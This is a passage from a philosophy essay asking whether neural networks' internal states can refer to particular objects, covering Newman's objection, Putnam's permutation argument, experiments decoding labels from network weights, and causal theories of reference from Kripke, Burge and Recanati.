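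$$R = \{(s_1,s_2),\ (s_2,s_3),\ (s_1,s_3)\}.$$

Mug A, mug B and bowl C stand on a shelf, from left to right. The relation "is to the left of" holds for (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C), so the three objects have the same structure as the network. The Moon, the Eiffel Tower and a teaspoon also have this structure under the relation "is bigger than". If you put these three in a different order, you can still list the three pairs that produce the pattern, even if no ordinary word expresses the relation. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, the claim that some things in the world have this structure means only that there are at least three things.

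Counting only genuine physical relations, and not arbitrary lists of pairs, makes structural claims more informative. But it doesn't determine what the three states represent, because being bigger than something is a genuine physical relation. Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", but Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that their solution effectively requires restricting the relations anyway.

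Another response is to fix the meanings of the words for things we can observe and leave the other terms open. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013), a theory's structural claim is then true exactly when the theory has a model that matches the observations and contains a suitable number of unobservable things. The claim therefore constrains what we observe, but its only requirement for unobservable things is that there be a suitable number of them.

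Some philosophers think Newman's objection is less damaging than it looks. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that structural claims are informative and may be the most we can hope for. Lutz, in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two interpretations of Russell. On the first, we know only how many things there are, while on the second we know a definite structure, which is far from trivial, but not which objects have it. The second may be enough for a theory of scientific knowledge, but not for a theory of reference, which has to explain why a state is about A and not B.

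Hilary Putnam's permutation argument goes further than Newman's objection, which allows us to choose new objects and relations to fit a pattern. Putnam argued that even settling which sentences in a language are true leaves open what its words refer to. Let "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma" name the three objects on the shelf. The table gives the ordinary assignment and one that replaces A with B, B with C, and C with A.

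| Expression | Ordinary assignment | Shifted assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | A | B |
| "Beta" | B | C |
| "Gamma" | C | A |
| "is a mug" | A, B | B, C |
| "is to the left of" | (A, B), (B, C), (A, C) | (B, C), (C, A), (B, A) |

"Alpha is a mug" is true on the ordinary assignment because A is on the list for "is a mug". It is also true on the shifted assignment because B is on the new list. "Gamma is a mug" is false both times, and "Alpha is to the left of Gamma" is true both times. The general reason is simple. If $I$ is the ordinary assignment and $\pi$ is the shift, then for any name $n$ and predicate $P$,

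$$I(n) \in I(P) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \pi(I(n)) \in \pi(I(P)).$$

The same holds for relations and for longer sentences built with words like "and", "not" and "every". So a complete list of the true sentences would not be enough to tell whether "Alpha" refers to A or B.

One could object to the shifted assignment because it makes "is a mug" apply to a bowl. If "mug" and "left of" keep their ordinary meanings, neither this shift nor any other rearrangement of the three objects works, because only A is to the left of both others and only C is to the right of both. So fixed general terms can sometimes distinguish every object in a small world.

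A description or internal structure can't fix a referent when the arrangement is symmetrical. If a bowl sits between two mugs, A and B, and we use only the words "mug", "bowl" and "next to", we can exchange A and B without changing the meaning of any general term, and every true sentence stays true. Strawson's universe has the same symmetry on a vast scale. The exchange is still possible even if history and surroundings determine general content, as Burge thinks.

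Putnam expected people to reply that "mug" refers to mugs because mugs cause us to use the word. He answered that this only adds more sentences, and that we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. But the reply is that causal relations themselves fix reference, rather than a sentence about them. If they do, they do so whether or not anyone has a theory about them.

One could also object that nobody starts with meaningless symbols. *Deterministic Theories* is about physics and does not discuss Putnam, but in it Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026) reject a similar picture, in which interpreting a theory means attaching its symbols to the world with "semantic glue". They think our symbols already have meaning because of their place in our wider cultural and cognitive practices. This seems right about the word "mug" in a physicist's notes, but it helps less with an unlabelled direction in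 a network's activation space, where the question is whether any such practice gives the direction a referent.

### Structure that a system uses

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) defines a *structural correspondence* as a pairing of internal states with outside things in which relations among the states match relations among the things. Most philosophers who explain representation through structure require a further condition, and Williams agrees that such correspondences are too common to create content by themselves. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent those asteroids.

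Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success at its tasks must depend on how closely those relations match the external structure. The asteroids don't meet this requirement because they have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams describes, comes close to testing this for language models. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations when the city's name appeared in the input. When they then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly.

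So the model seems to use something like a map. However, the map might correspond to patterns in how people write about cities, and match the geography only because those patterns do. To find out, researchers would have to vary the map's match with geography and its match with word statistics separately, and compare how each affects the model's success. Chen and colleagues varied only the match with geography. Williams concludes that training on text alone doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing the real world, and that whether any model does so by exploiting a correspondence with it is an open empirical question.

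Williams's condition doesn't make reference purely structural, because what counts as success depends partly on facts outside the model, including its training. If there were a duplicate Earth, the model's internal map would fit both planets equally well. An advocate of Williams's account could say that the map represents our planet because success here explains the model's abilities. But that explanation relies on the model's connection to our planet as well as the map's structure.

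Collins (2009) argues in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems* that structure alone leaves content open because many systems can share one structure. He sees this as an advantage in explaining predication, since a predicate also applies to many things. But reference is a relation to something specific, so he explains it by causal history. His theory, which is about organisms, resembles Burge's separation of attributives from their application.

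### Recovering a digit from the connections of a network

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, offers experimental evidence that structure can sometimes determine content. He defines the *ambiguity* of a representation as

$$\text{Ambiguity} = H(I \mid R),$$

where $R$ is the representation, $I$ ranges over its possible interpretations, and $H$ measures uncertainty as it did for the two mugs. If a state could stand for any of ten digits with equal probability, its ambiguity is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If only one interpretation is possible, its ambiguity is zero.

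Lässig trained small networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input units, one for each pixel, two middle layers of 50 units each, and ten output units for the digits 0 to 9. He trained some networks in the standard way and others with *dropout*, which randomly switched off 20% of the units in the middle layers during training. He left a third group untrained. The two trained groups classified the pictures about equally well.

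Lässig then shuffled the output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for from the weights alone. Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, which define an arrow in 50-dimensional space. He computed the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows, giving a 10-by-10 table of similarities. For example, the units for 4 and 9 might have similar incoming weights because the two digits look alike.

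He needed a reference to interpret the tables, so he averaged those of five networks whose output labels he knew. For each of ten test networks, he tried all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orderings of the output units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference. This matching identified 100% of the units in the dropout networks, 38% in the standard ones, and 12% in the untrained ones. Guessing would identify 10%.

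Lässig also trained a second network, the *learned decoder*, to identify one output unit from the whole table of similarities. It was right about 75% of the time for networks trained with dropout, 25% for standard ones and 10% for untrained ones. It did much worse when it received only the similarities between the target unit and the other nine. Lässig suggests that dropout forces units for similar digits to rely on shared features, which gives the whole table a more distinctive pattern.

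When Lässig kept only two output units, the matching did no better than guessing, at 50%. This is what one would expect, because with two units the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $c$ is their similarity, and exchanging the units leaves it unchanged. It is the same symmetry as in the row with a mug on each side of the bowl. As Lässig added units, the accuracy relative to guessing rose steadily, because larger tables usually have fewer symmetries.

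The results show that networks with different random starting points can develop very similar patterns of connections. They don't show that the pattern alone makes a unit stand for 3, because the matching depends on reference networks with known labels. If someone had swapped the labels 3 and 8 on all five reference networks, the matching would have worked just as well, but it would have assigned the label 8 to every unit that responds to 3s. Similarly, laying an unlabelled map over a labelled one is a good way to identify the towns, but it doesn't explain how the labels got their meaning.

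Lässig considers the objection that his methods are external decoders. He replies that they discover structure in the networks, whereas an arbitrary file format imposes an interpretation. His reply holds for the structure but not for the labels. He also acknowledges that he measured $H(I \mid R, C)$, where the context $C$ includes the type of network, the data set and the question to be decoded. Given that context, only ten interpretations were possible.

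Lässig thinks this limitation is practical, since a classifier could also tell from the weights whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. It was right 99.8% of the time for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. But it had learned from labelled examples too, and it chose between only two data sets. A more general decoder would presumably also need examples whose interpretation somebody already knew.

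The matching always recovers a class of digits, never one particular inscription. If Anna writes a 3 on an envelope and Ben writes one on a cheque, the same output unit responds to both. The matching uses only the weights, which don't change when the network receives a new picture, so it can't show whose 3 is in the picture.

In a second experiment, Lässig tried to recover each input unit's position in the picture. The learned decoder's predictions of distance from the centre explained about 84% of the variation for standard networks and 70% for dropout networks. But several pixels share each distance, including at least one in each corner region of the grid, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show which pixel a unit corresponded to.

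### Conscious experience and the object it concerns

Lässig's interest in ambiguity comes from the study of consciousness. One program can read a string of bits as a picture and another as music, but a person's experience of a red square could not equally be an experience of a green triangle. He concludes that if conscious experience depends on internal brain states alone, those states must encode their content unambiguously. He thinks unambiguous content is necessary for consciousness but probably not sufficient, and he doesn't claim that his networks are conscious.

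If experience depends only on internal states, then two people in the same internal state have the same experience. Concluding that they also represent the same things requires the further assumption that their experience consists in representing something. Lässig mostly works within a theory that accepts this assumption, but thinks the constraint also holds outside that theory. Someone who rejects the assumption could say that Adam and his counterpart on Twin-Earth have the same experience when they drink from a tap, although only Adam has a thought about water.

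Another problem is that he measured how well an observer can infer a unit's content from its connections, which is slightly different from what the conditional requires. A brain state could completely determine an experience even if no observer could work out which experience it was. So the 38% result shows that the standard networks' content is harder to read from this table than the dropout networks' content, but not that it is less determinate.

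Even if we grant the additional assumption, it applies only to general content. Something internal would have to make the experience of a red square an experience of red rather than green, but nothing internal would have to make it an experience of this red square rather than an identical one. The theory rules out an internal basis for that second distinction. If Alfred is in the same internal state in front of either apple, and his experience depends on that state alone, his experience must be the same with both. Which apple he sees must depend on something else. Schellenberg, as a particularist, would reject the starting point.

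Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, separates meaning from reference in a similar way. According to the theory, an experience corresponds to a structure of causes and effects within a system. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) identify the meaning of an experience with how it feels, and hold that both depend entirely on that structure. The meaning is therefore the same whether the experience happens in a dream or is triggered by something outside the system.

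They illustrate this with a simulated system that detects short lines, which they call segments, in a row of on-or-off inputs. In one environment, a process regularly switches on three neighbouring inputs at once. In another, there are only processes that switch on two neighbours, but sometimes two of them overlap and produce the same three-input pattern. In a third, the inputs are random and the pattern appears by chance. The system responds identically each time, so the theory assigns it the same meaning, "segment". But Mayner and colleagues think that only in the first environment is there something for this meaning to refer to. (They use "refer" for a relation to causal features of the environment, which is broader than reference to a particular.)

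Lässig takes the relevant structure to be the similarities between weights, while Mayner and colleagues take it to be what each unit would do in every possible state of the system. They describe two systems with the same activity pattern whose units would behave differently in other circumstances, and the theory assigns the pattern a different meaning in each. The theory also requires the parts of a system to influence one another in both directions. Signals in Lässig's networks travel only from input to output, so the theory would presumably assign them no intrinsic meaning, even if they are easy to decode.

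Mayner and colleagues do measure one causal relation to the outside, which they call the *triggering coefficient*. Let $q$ be the probability that a group of units is in a certain state, averaged over all possible stimuli, and let $p$ be its probability given the actual stimulus. When the stimulus makes the state more likely, the coefficient is

$$t = \frac{\log_2(p/q)}{\log_2(1/q)}.$$

If $q = 1/8$ and $p = 1/2$, then $t = 2/3$. If the stimulus guarantees the state, $t = 1$, and if it makes no difference, $t = 0$. So the coefficient can distinguish an experience triggered by a stimulus from one that arose internally, as in a dream. But the "stimulus" here is the state of the sensory inputs, not the object that produced it. Two identical mugs that produced the same inputs would give the same coefficient, so identifying which mug was there would require tracing the cause back beyond the sensors.

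## What causal link reference to a particular requires

A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as closely, but it is still a photograph of Judy, even if it comes out so badly that it looks like neither sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits the example to Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 explained a picture's subject by what caused the picture instead of by resemblance. The image files of mugs A and B also resemble both mugs equally. A causal theorist can say that the classifier's state was about A on the first run because A had reflected the light into the camera.

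The condition behind this answer is:

> An occurrence $o$ of a representation refers to a particular $x$ only if $x$ caused $o$ in a suitable way.

The condition concerns the token-level cause, meaning what caused this particular occurrence of the state, rather than what caused that kind of state to form. The words "only if" make causation necessary for reference but not sufficient.

Burge accepts a causal condition for perception. According to *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (Altschul, 2015), Burge holds that a perception of an object as having a property is accurate exactly when the object caused the perception and has the property.

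Crawford (2018), in *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought*, shows where the condition fits into Burge's account of truth. Suppose that Ralph sees a raccoon in his garden and says, "That is wounded." In simplified form, Burge's rule is:

> If Ralph refers with "that" to $x$, then his sentence is true if and only if $x$ is wounded.

The rule applies only once Ralph has referred to a particular animal, and it doesn't explain what makes him refer to that one. Burge holds that in perception, Ralph refers to the raccoon because it affects his senses. Ralph doesn't have to think about this causal link. Some philosophers have suggested that his thought is really "the object causing this visual experience is wounded", but Crawford objects that young children can think about the animals they see without having a concept of causation.

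### Perception, memory and chains of use

A particular can cause an occurrence in several ways. The simplest is present perception. While Ralph looks at the raccoon, light from it reaches his eyes and produces his thought.

People also refer to things they perceived earlier. Echeverri, in *Object Files, Properties, and Perceptual Content*, describes watching a distant figure walk towards you until you recognise an old friend, Pierre. Many cognitive scientists think that your visual system opens an *object file*, a temporary representation that stores information about one object and tracks it as the same object over time. When you recognise Pierre, you link the object file to a long-term file that holds your memories of his face and name. If he then walks behind a wall, no light from him reaches you, but you can still think "he'll be out in a second" about him, because your visual system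 opened the object file when you saw him.

Keeping track of an individual is different from recognising one, because the two files can refer to different individuals. If the man is really Pierre's twin brother, the object file refers to the brother, whom you have been watching, while the long-term file refers to Pierre, whom you met years ago.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes how names let people refer to things they have never perceived. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on. Through such a chain, someone who knows only that Feynman is some physicist can still refer to him. The speaker doesn't need to know the chain and may even be wrong about it. Kripke imagines a man who learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but who thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator,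 because reference depends on where he actually got the name.

Keith Donnellan published a similar picture in 1970, the year of Kripke's lectures. Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, points out that Peter Geach had published one in 1969. Geach compared names with Catholic bishops. A man is a true bishop if a chain of consecrations leads back to the Apostles, whether or not anybody knows the chain.

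Donnellan also argued that speakers can use a description to refer to someone who doesn't fit it. *Singular Thought* (Bell, 2023) adapts one of Donnellan's examples, in which you tell a friend at a party, "The man drinking the martini in the corner is intoxicated." On Donnellan's view, you can refer to the man you are looking at even if his glass contains water. Recanati explains this with a *mental file*, a representation that stores information about one individual. Your file on the man began when you saw him, and the information in it, such as "drinking a martini", may be wrong.

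Speakers often combine these routes. In *Reference and Context*, Chastain treats perceptions, memories and beliefs as the links between a speaker's words and the things they refer to. He uses "refer" so broadly that a blue line on a map refers to the Mississippi. He thinks chains of reference mainly begin with somebody perceiving the thing, according to *Why perception is not singular reference* (1989), whose title contradicts his account of perception.

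### Which of the many causes counts

A causal chain can lead back to a person without making a word refer to that person. In one of Kripke's examples, the name "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use it probably don't refer to him. In another, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person then uses the name to refer to the aardvark, even though the causal chain leads back to the emperor. Kripke therefore requires that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from.

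Kripke doubts that even this is enough. Suppose a teacher wants to tell the class that somebody once squared the circle, and uses the first name that comes to mind, "George Smith", which happens to be his neighbour's. It isn't clear that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. Kripke claims only to offer a better picture than the description theory, not exact conditions for reference.

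Perception raises a similar problem. The causes of the classifier's state include mug A, the glaze on its near side, the lamp, the image on the sensor and the factory that made the mug. In a comparable example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears a dog, and the sound, the vibrating eardrum and a moving bone in the middle ear all help to cause the listener's state. A causal theory has to explain why that state is about the dog rather than one of these other causes.

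This question is easy to confuse with Fodor's disjunction problem, which concerns general content. Suppose a fox in the fog puts you into the state that dogs usually put you into. A theory of general content has to explain why that state doesn't represent dogs-or-foxes, which requires a reason to disregard the fox. But on a theory of reference, the state has to refer to the fox, since it is the animal you are looking at and mistaking for a dog.

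A rule that works for general content may fail for reference. Stampe proposed that only causes that operate in normal conditions determine what a state represents, just as the number of rings in a tree stump shows the tree's age only if the weather was fairly normal. Fog isn't a normal viewing condition, so a state caused by a fox seen in fog can still represent dogs. But if the same rule applied to reference, the state couldn't refer to that fox.

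Appealing to normal conditions doesn't settle a state's general content either, because even in good light a dog produces an image on your retina, and the state might represent that image instead of the dog. Other theorists appeal to functions that come from natural selection or learning, or to dependencies among laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal is generally accepted, and these attempts risk assuming the notion of meaning they are meant to explain.

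Altschul defends Burge against the disjunction problem by arguing that anti-individualism rules out contents that would make error impossible. If he is right, when you mistake a fox in fog for a dog, your state represents dogs and not dogs-or-foxes. This still doesn't determine whether the state refers on this occasion to the fox, the fog or the image on your retina.

A particular can also cause a state by the wrong route. The usual examples are drugs, electrodes and blows to the head, any of which might make someone seem to see a dog. Suppose the classifier's camera points at a blank wall, and mug A falls off a shelf onto the computer. The impact causes an electrical fault that happens to put the classifier into its mug state. Mug A caused the state, and the attributive "mug" is true of A. But the state is no more about A than it would be about a book that fell and caused the same fault.

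### What guidance by attributives can rule out

The falling mug differs from the photographed one in how its features affect the state. A falling bowl could have caused exactly the same fault, but a bowl in front of the camera would have put the classifier in a different state. We can therefore require that the state depend on the object's features, which is close to what Recanati calls an informational link.

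This requirement rules out the falling mug. It also rules out the lamp if a lamp of another shape would have led to the same state. It doesn't rule out the image on the sensor, because a different image would have led to a different state.

Burge's idea that attributives guide reference can help here. The classifier's state attributes being a mug, and perhaps being solid and bounded, but an image on a sensor is neither a mug nor solid. Burge can also appeal to the perceptual constancies. For example, Altschul explains that an edge in the light reaching the retina may come from a change in a surface's colour or from a shadow across it. The visual system treats a fuzzy edge, or a difference in brightness of more than ten to one, as a sign of a shadow. So you can see a page as uniformly white while the pattern on your retina changes a great deal, and your perceptual state depends more closely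 on the page than on any one pattern.

The perceptual system can make mistakes about a particular and still refer to it. If someone shines a sharp-edged spotlight on a pavement, you may see the lit part as made of a different material. Your perception still refers to that pavement, because other attributives are true of it and the light reaching your eyes came from it.

Guidance does not rule out every wrong cause. The factory shaped mug A in a mould, and a different mould would have changed both the mug and the classifier's state. The mould is also solid and bounded. Burge requires only that at least one attributive be true of the referent, so the mould passes both tests. But nobody would say that the classifier's state was about the mould.

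Tightening the test to choose the cause that fits the most attributives would favour the mug over its mould, but it would give the wrong answer when an attributive is false of the thing in view. Suppose someone makes a clay dummy from a cast of a real mug, and the camera photographs the dummy. The real mug is among the causes of the classifier's state, the state depends on its shape, and "mug" is true of it but not of the dummy. The tighter test would therefore choose the real mug, which may be far from the camera, when the classifier has in fact misclassified the dummy as a mug.

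A better approach is to ask how the system separates an object from its surroundings. The philosopher John Campbell distinguishes between using a property to single out an object and judging that the object has the property. For example, infants without a concept of colour can still use colour to separate a ball from the carpet. Echeverri objects that Campbell's account becomes circular unless the system represents something about the object. He proposes representations that help to individuate the object, but he does not define the referent as whatever uniquely fits a description.

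Either account could explain why the state concerns the dummy and not the mould or the original mug, since only the dummy is in the scene for the system to separate from its background. But neither makes it obvious that the referent is the whole dummy and not just its visible surface. Burge would say that perceptual systems developed to deal with bodies, because animals need to eat them, avoid them and navigate around them. That history is a type-level cause, and it helps determine which token-level cause counts. For a network, training would presumably have to play the same role.

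### Neptune, the unborn and numbers

The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was disturbing it. Suppose he named this planet "Neptune" before anyone had seen it. Le Verrier would then seem to have referred to a planet that nobody had perceived. Kripke says only "if" Le Verrier named it this way, and the argument needs only that he could have.

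On Kripke's account, the description "the planet that disturbs Uranus" fixed the reference of the name "Neptune" but didn't give its meaning. If Neptune had been knocked off course a million years earlier, it wouldn't have disturbed Uranus, but it would still have been Neptune. So a name can start out referring to a thing because that thing fits a description.

But the description itself relied on earlier reference, because it named Uranus, which astronomers had observed. If the universe contained a duplicate solar system, the duplicate Neptune would not fit the description, because it would disturb the duplicate Uranus.

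Neptune was also among the causes of the name. The planet pulled on Uranus, which changed what astronomers saw through their telescopes, and their observations led Le Verrier to his hypothesis. The astronomer Herschel claimed that one could "see" Neptune in the disturbances to Uranus's orbit. The example therefore shows that reference can occur without perception of the referent, but not that it can occur without a causal link.

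Police who called an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper" had a similar link to him, through the bodies of his victims. In other cases it is hard to say whether the link is strong enough. Recanati adapts an example from Stephen Schiffer in which someone sees huge footprints on a beach and says, "He must be a giant." If the person saw a toe sticking out of the sand instead, we would be much more tempted to say that the thought is about that particular man.

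A person who doesn't exist yet is a clearer test, because the person can't have caused anything. The philosopher David Kaplan introduced the name "Newman 1" for the first child to be born in the next century. Assuming there will be exactly one such child, the description fits one person, but no causal link runs from that person to anyone now alive. Someone who says "Newman 1 will be bald" might be referring to that child, or might only mean that the first child of the next century, whoever that is, will be bald. Recanati thinks that people have no clear intuition that such thoughts are about a particular individual.

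Parents may choose the name "Anna" for a child they haven't conceived yet. Anna can't have caused their use of the name either, but they expect to meet her, and after her birth they will use the name in the ordinary way. Whether their earlier thoughts were about her depends on how much weight one gives this expectation.

Numbers are a different kind of problem, because if the number 7 is a particular, someone who thinks about it refers to something that has no effects. Crawford reports that Burge came to regard thoughts about numbers as *de re*, although they contain no context-dependent element like "that". Burge's general account of *de re* representation requires a competence to attribute properties to the object without inference, and someone who knows that 7 is odd may well have this competence. So a causal link can't be required for all reference, but it may still be required for reference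 to mugs, bridges and people.

### Acquaintance, anticipation and significance

Philosophers have mostly discussed Neptune and Newman 1 as test cases for *singular thought*, which is thought directly about a particular rather than about whatever fits a description. Bertrand Russell held that such thought requires *acquaintance* with the object. In 1903 he thought we could be acquainted with ordinary people, but by 1912 he had limited acquaintance to things like our own sensations. Later philosophers have mostly returned to broader versions of the requirement.

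Gareth Evans held a strict version, on which only someone in actual informational contact with an object can have singular thoughts about it. He introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. According to Evans, the name doesn't produce a new thought, because believing that Julius was rich is the same state as believing that the inventor of the zip was rich. The two beliefs rest on the same evidence and lead to the same expectations.

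Donnellan argued similarly about Neptune. If naming the planet had been enough to give Le Verrier a singular thought about it, he could have learned that Neptune disturbs Uranus, if any planet does, just by deciding how to use a word. Donnellan thought this absurd and concluded that the name referred to Neptune without giving Le Verrier such a thought.

Recanati takes a middle position. On his view, a mental file's function is to store information gained through acquaintance with an object. Someone can open a file before they are acquainted with the object, as long as they expect to be. If they are right, their thoughts in the meantime are already singular. Le Verrier's early thoughts about Neptune were singular because astronomers soon observed it. He later postulated another planet, "Vulcan", to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, so on Recanati's view Le Verrier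 had a mental file but no singular thought.

The vehicle of a thought is distinct from its content. Le Verrier's Vulcan file may have worked just like his Neptune file, storing calculations and guiding his plans for observation, though only Neptune exists. So finding a file in someone's head, or something like one in a network, doesn't show that it refers to anything.

Recanati's view has an odd consequence, however. Suppose that two astronomers each infer the existence of a planet and name it. Observers find the first planet, but a collision destroys the second before anyone can see it. Both planets existed and both caused the calculations. But according to Recanati, only the first astronomer had singular thoughts, and this difference depends on events that happened after the astronomers had their thoughts.

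Robin Jeshion thinks people open a mental file on an individual when that individual matters to their plans, projects or feelings. They don't need to be acquainted with the individual, even in the future. This explains why the police had singular thoughts about Jack the Ripper, while someone who casually wonders who left a footprint may not have singular thoughts about that person. Jeshion also allows singular thoughts about things that don't exist, such as Vulcan.

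Recanati replies that if an individual matters to our plans, we normally expect some contact with them. This is often true, but suppose an old woman writes a letter for Newman 1 to open at eighteen. The child matters a great deal to her project, but she knows she will never get any information from the child. Jeshion can say that the woman's thoughts are about this child in particular, while Recanati has to say they concern whoever is born first.

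Kaplan came close to the most permissive view, that a descriptive name is always enough. He argued that language lets us have thoughts we couldn't have otherwise, and that we could have singular thoughts about anyone we can describe, just by introducing a name. But he added that people rarely do this, since there is usually no point in naming, say, whoever will be the next president of Brazil.

| What singular thought requires | Neptune before anyone saw it | Vulcan | Newman 1 |
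|---|---|---|---|
| Actual acquaintance (Evans) | No | No | No |
| Acquaintance, or correctly expecting it (Recanati) | Yes | No | No, unless the thinker will have contact with the child |
| Significance to the thinker (Jeshion) | Yes | Yes | Only if the child matters to the thinker |
| A descriptive name | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Geirsson, in *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, separates reference from singular thought more sharply. If a friend tells you that his new neighbour Travis has just retired, your use of "Travis" refers to the neighbour because your friend passed the name on to you. But you can think of Travis only by description, as your friend's newly retired neighbour. Geirsson concludes that a chain of use is enough for reference, but that singular thought also requires you to be acquainted with the object and to have consciously attended to it.

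Part of this dispute may be verbal. Bell argues that philosophers use "singular thought" for several different notions, and that they should say what they want to use each one for. We can find out whether a network's state refers to a particular without deciding whether it is also a singular thought in Geirsson's sense. Deciding that would require settling whether a network can consciously attend to anything.

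We also shouldn't rely too much on how people report thoughts. Suppose John believes that every six-year-old can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. Ann is six, and John has never heard of her, but you can tell her, "John believes that you can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." In a sense this is true, and the philosophers Hawthorne and Manley accept that John therefore has a singular thought about Ann. Recanati thinks this view abolishes the distinction between singular and general thought, because John's belief is as general as a belief can be. Similarly, someone who points at Anna's mug and says that the classifier represents it as a mug may be reporting a state that is only about mugs in general.

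### Two versions of the causal condition

The causal condition has a strong and a weak version, both compatible with these cases. They apply only to *concrete* particulars, things that can have effects, so numbers are not counterexamples. Let $o$ be an occurrence of a state in a network and $x$ a concrete particular.

- *Strong condition:* $o$ refers to $x$ only if $x$ affected the network through a sensor, either on this run or earlier, and $o$ depends on information from that contact.
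- *Weak condition:* $o$ refers to $x$ only if a causal route leads from $x$ to $o$ through perception, measurement, memory or the passing on of a name. Parts of this route may run through other people.

The strong condition resembles Evans's requirement of acquaintance, but without any assumption about consciousness. The weak condition allows reference through Kripke's chains of use, and it allows Le Verrier to refer to Neptune before anyone has seen it. Newman 1 fails both conditions, so anyone convinced that we can already refer to that child has to reject the causal condition altogether. This seems a weak reason to reject the condition, because our intuitions about Newman 1 are so unclear.

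When the classifier processes the photograph of mug A, that mug meets both conditions and mug B meets neither. By contrast, Gödel never affected a text-only language model through a sensor, so the model could refer to him only if meeting the weak condition is enough.

More than one object can meet even the strong condition. Suppose again that the training pictures included thousands of photographs of mug A labeled "Anna's mug", and that the classifier gives this label to a photograph of mug B. B affected the camera on this run, while A affected the network's weights during training. If the weights count as a kind of memory, both mugs meet the condition. A person could have an object file on B and a long-term file on A, as with Pierre and his brother. A classifier that produces only a label may have nothing corresponding to two separate files, in which case it is unclear which mug its state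 refers to, if either.

Names raise a different difficulty, because a name can refer to someone even if it carries no accurate information about them. Kripke's example is the prophet Jonah. According to biblical scholars, he existed, but perhaps no fish swallowed him and he never preached in Nineveh. The name still refers to him because each speaker who passed it on intended to use it as the previous speaker did. A network that learns the name from text would presumably need some counterpart of this intention. Without one, its use of "Jonah" might be connected to the prophet only in the way that the name of a pet aardvark called "Napoleon" is connected to the emperor.

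## Vision networks and the object in front of the camera

A network with a camera can meet the strong causal condition, because light from a particular mug reaches the sensor and the network's state then depends on the mug's features. An automatic door can also meet it, because whoever walks up to the door affects its sensor, and the sensor's state then depends on how that person moves. Yet few people would say that this state refers to anyone. Burge's account offers a reason, which is that responding to something is not enough to count as perceiving it.

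### Registering a stimulus and perceiving an object

Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, distinguishes perception from registering information. A state registers a feature of the environment when the feature causes the state and the state has the function of correlating with the feature. The earliest stages of human vision only register light, and the door's sensor plausibly does something similar. Unlike states that only register information, perceptual states can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge distinguishes them by perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property or a particular as the same under very different stimulation.

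A round dinner plate seen from an angle casts an elliptical image on your retina. Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, explain that you sense this ellipse but don't perceive it. Your visual system uses it, along with cues such as shading, to estimate that the plate is round and tilted. You go on seeing a round plate even as the ellipse changes when you walk around the table, whereas the door's sensor has no comparable ability.

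Constancy for a property is different from constancy for a particular. You can see a plate as round from both ends of the table without seeing it as the same plate. If someone replaced it with an identical plate while you walked from one end to the other, your shape constancy would be unaffected.

Constancy also depends on differences in the image. Burge and Burge point out that if a tilted circle and an upright ellipse produced identical images, including shading and texture, people couldn't tell them apart. So the classifier's inability to tell mug A from mug B when their image files are identical doesn't show that it lacks constancy.

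### Constancy across viewpoint and lighting

The strongest recent evidence about networks concerns viewpoint. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a network that learned from sets of pictures, each set showing one scene from several places. VGGT was trained to predict where each camera stood and how far away each visible point was. Neither its design nor its training goal was specific to objects.

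Each trial of the test used three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object. The task was to find the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs and tables, while others were computer-generated abstract shapes. More than 300 people also did the task.

Bonnen and colleagues gave VGGT no training on this task. They used the confidence values that it produces together with its distance estimates. Leaving out a term that concerns how distances change between neighbouring pixels, the training penalty for one pixel is roughly

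$$c\,|\hat{d} - d| - \alpha \log c,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the estimated distance, $d$ is the true distance, $c$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises low confidence. For an error of a given size, the penalty is lowest when $c = \alpha/|\hat{d}-d|$, so halving the error doubles the best confidence. Bonnen and colleagues expected confidence to be high when two pictures show the same surfaces, since the network can then match points between them. They ran VGGT on every pair of pictures and chose as the odd one out the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

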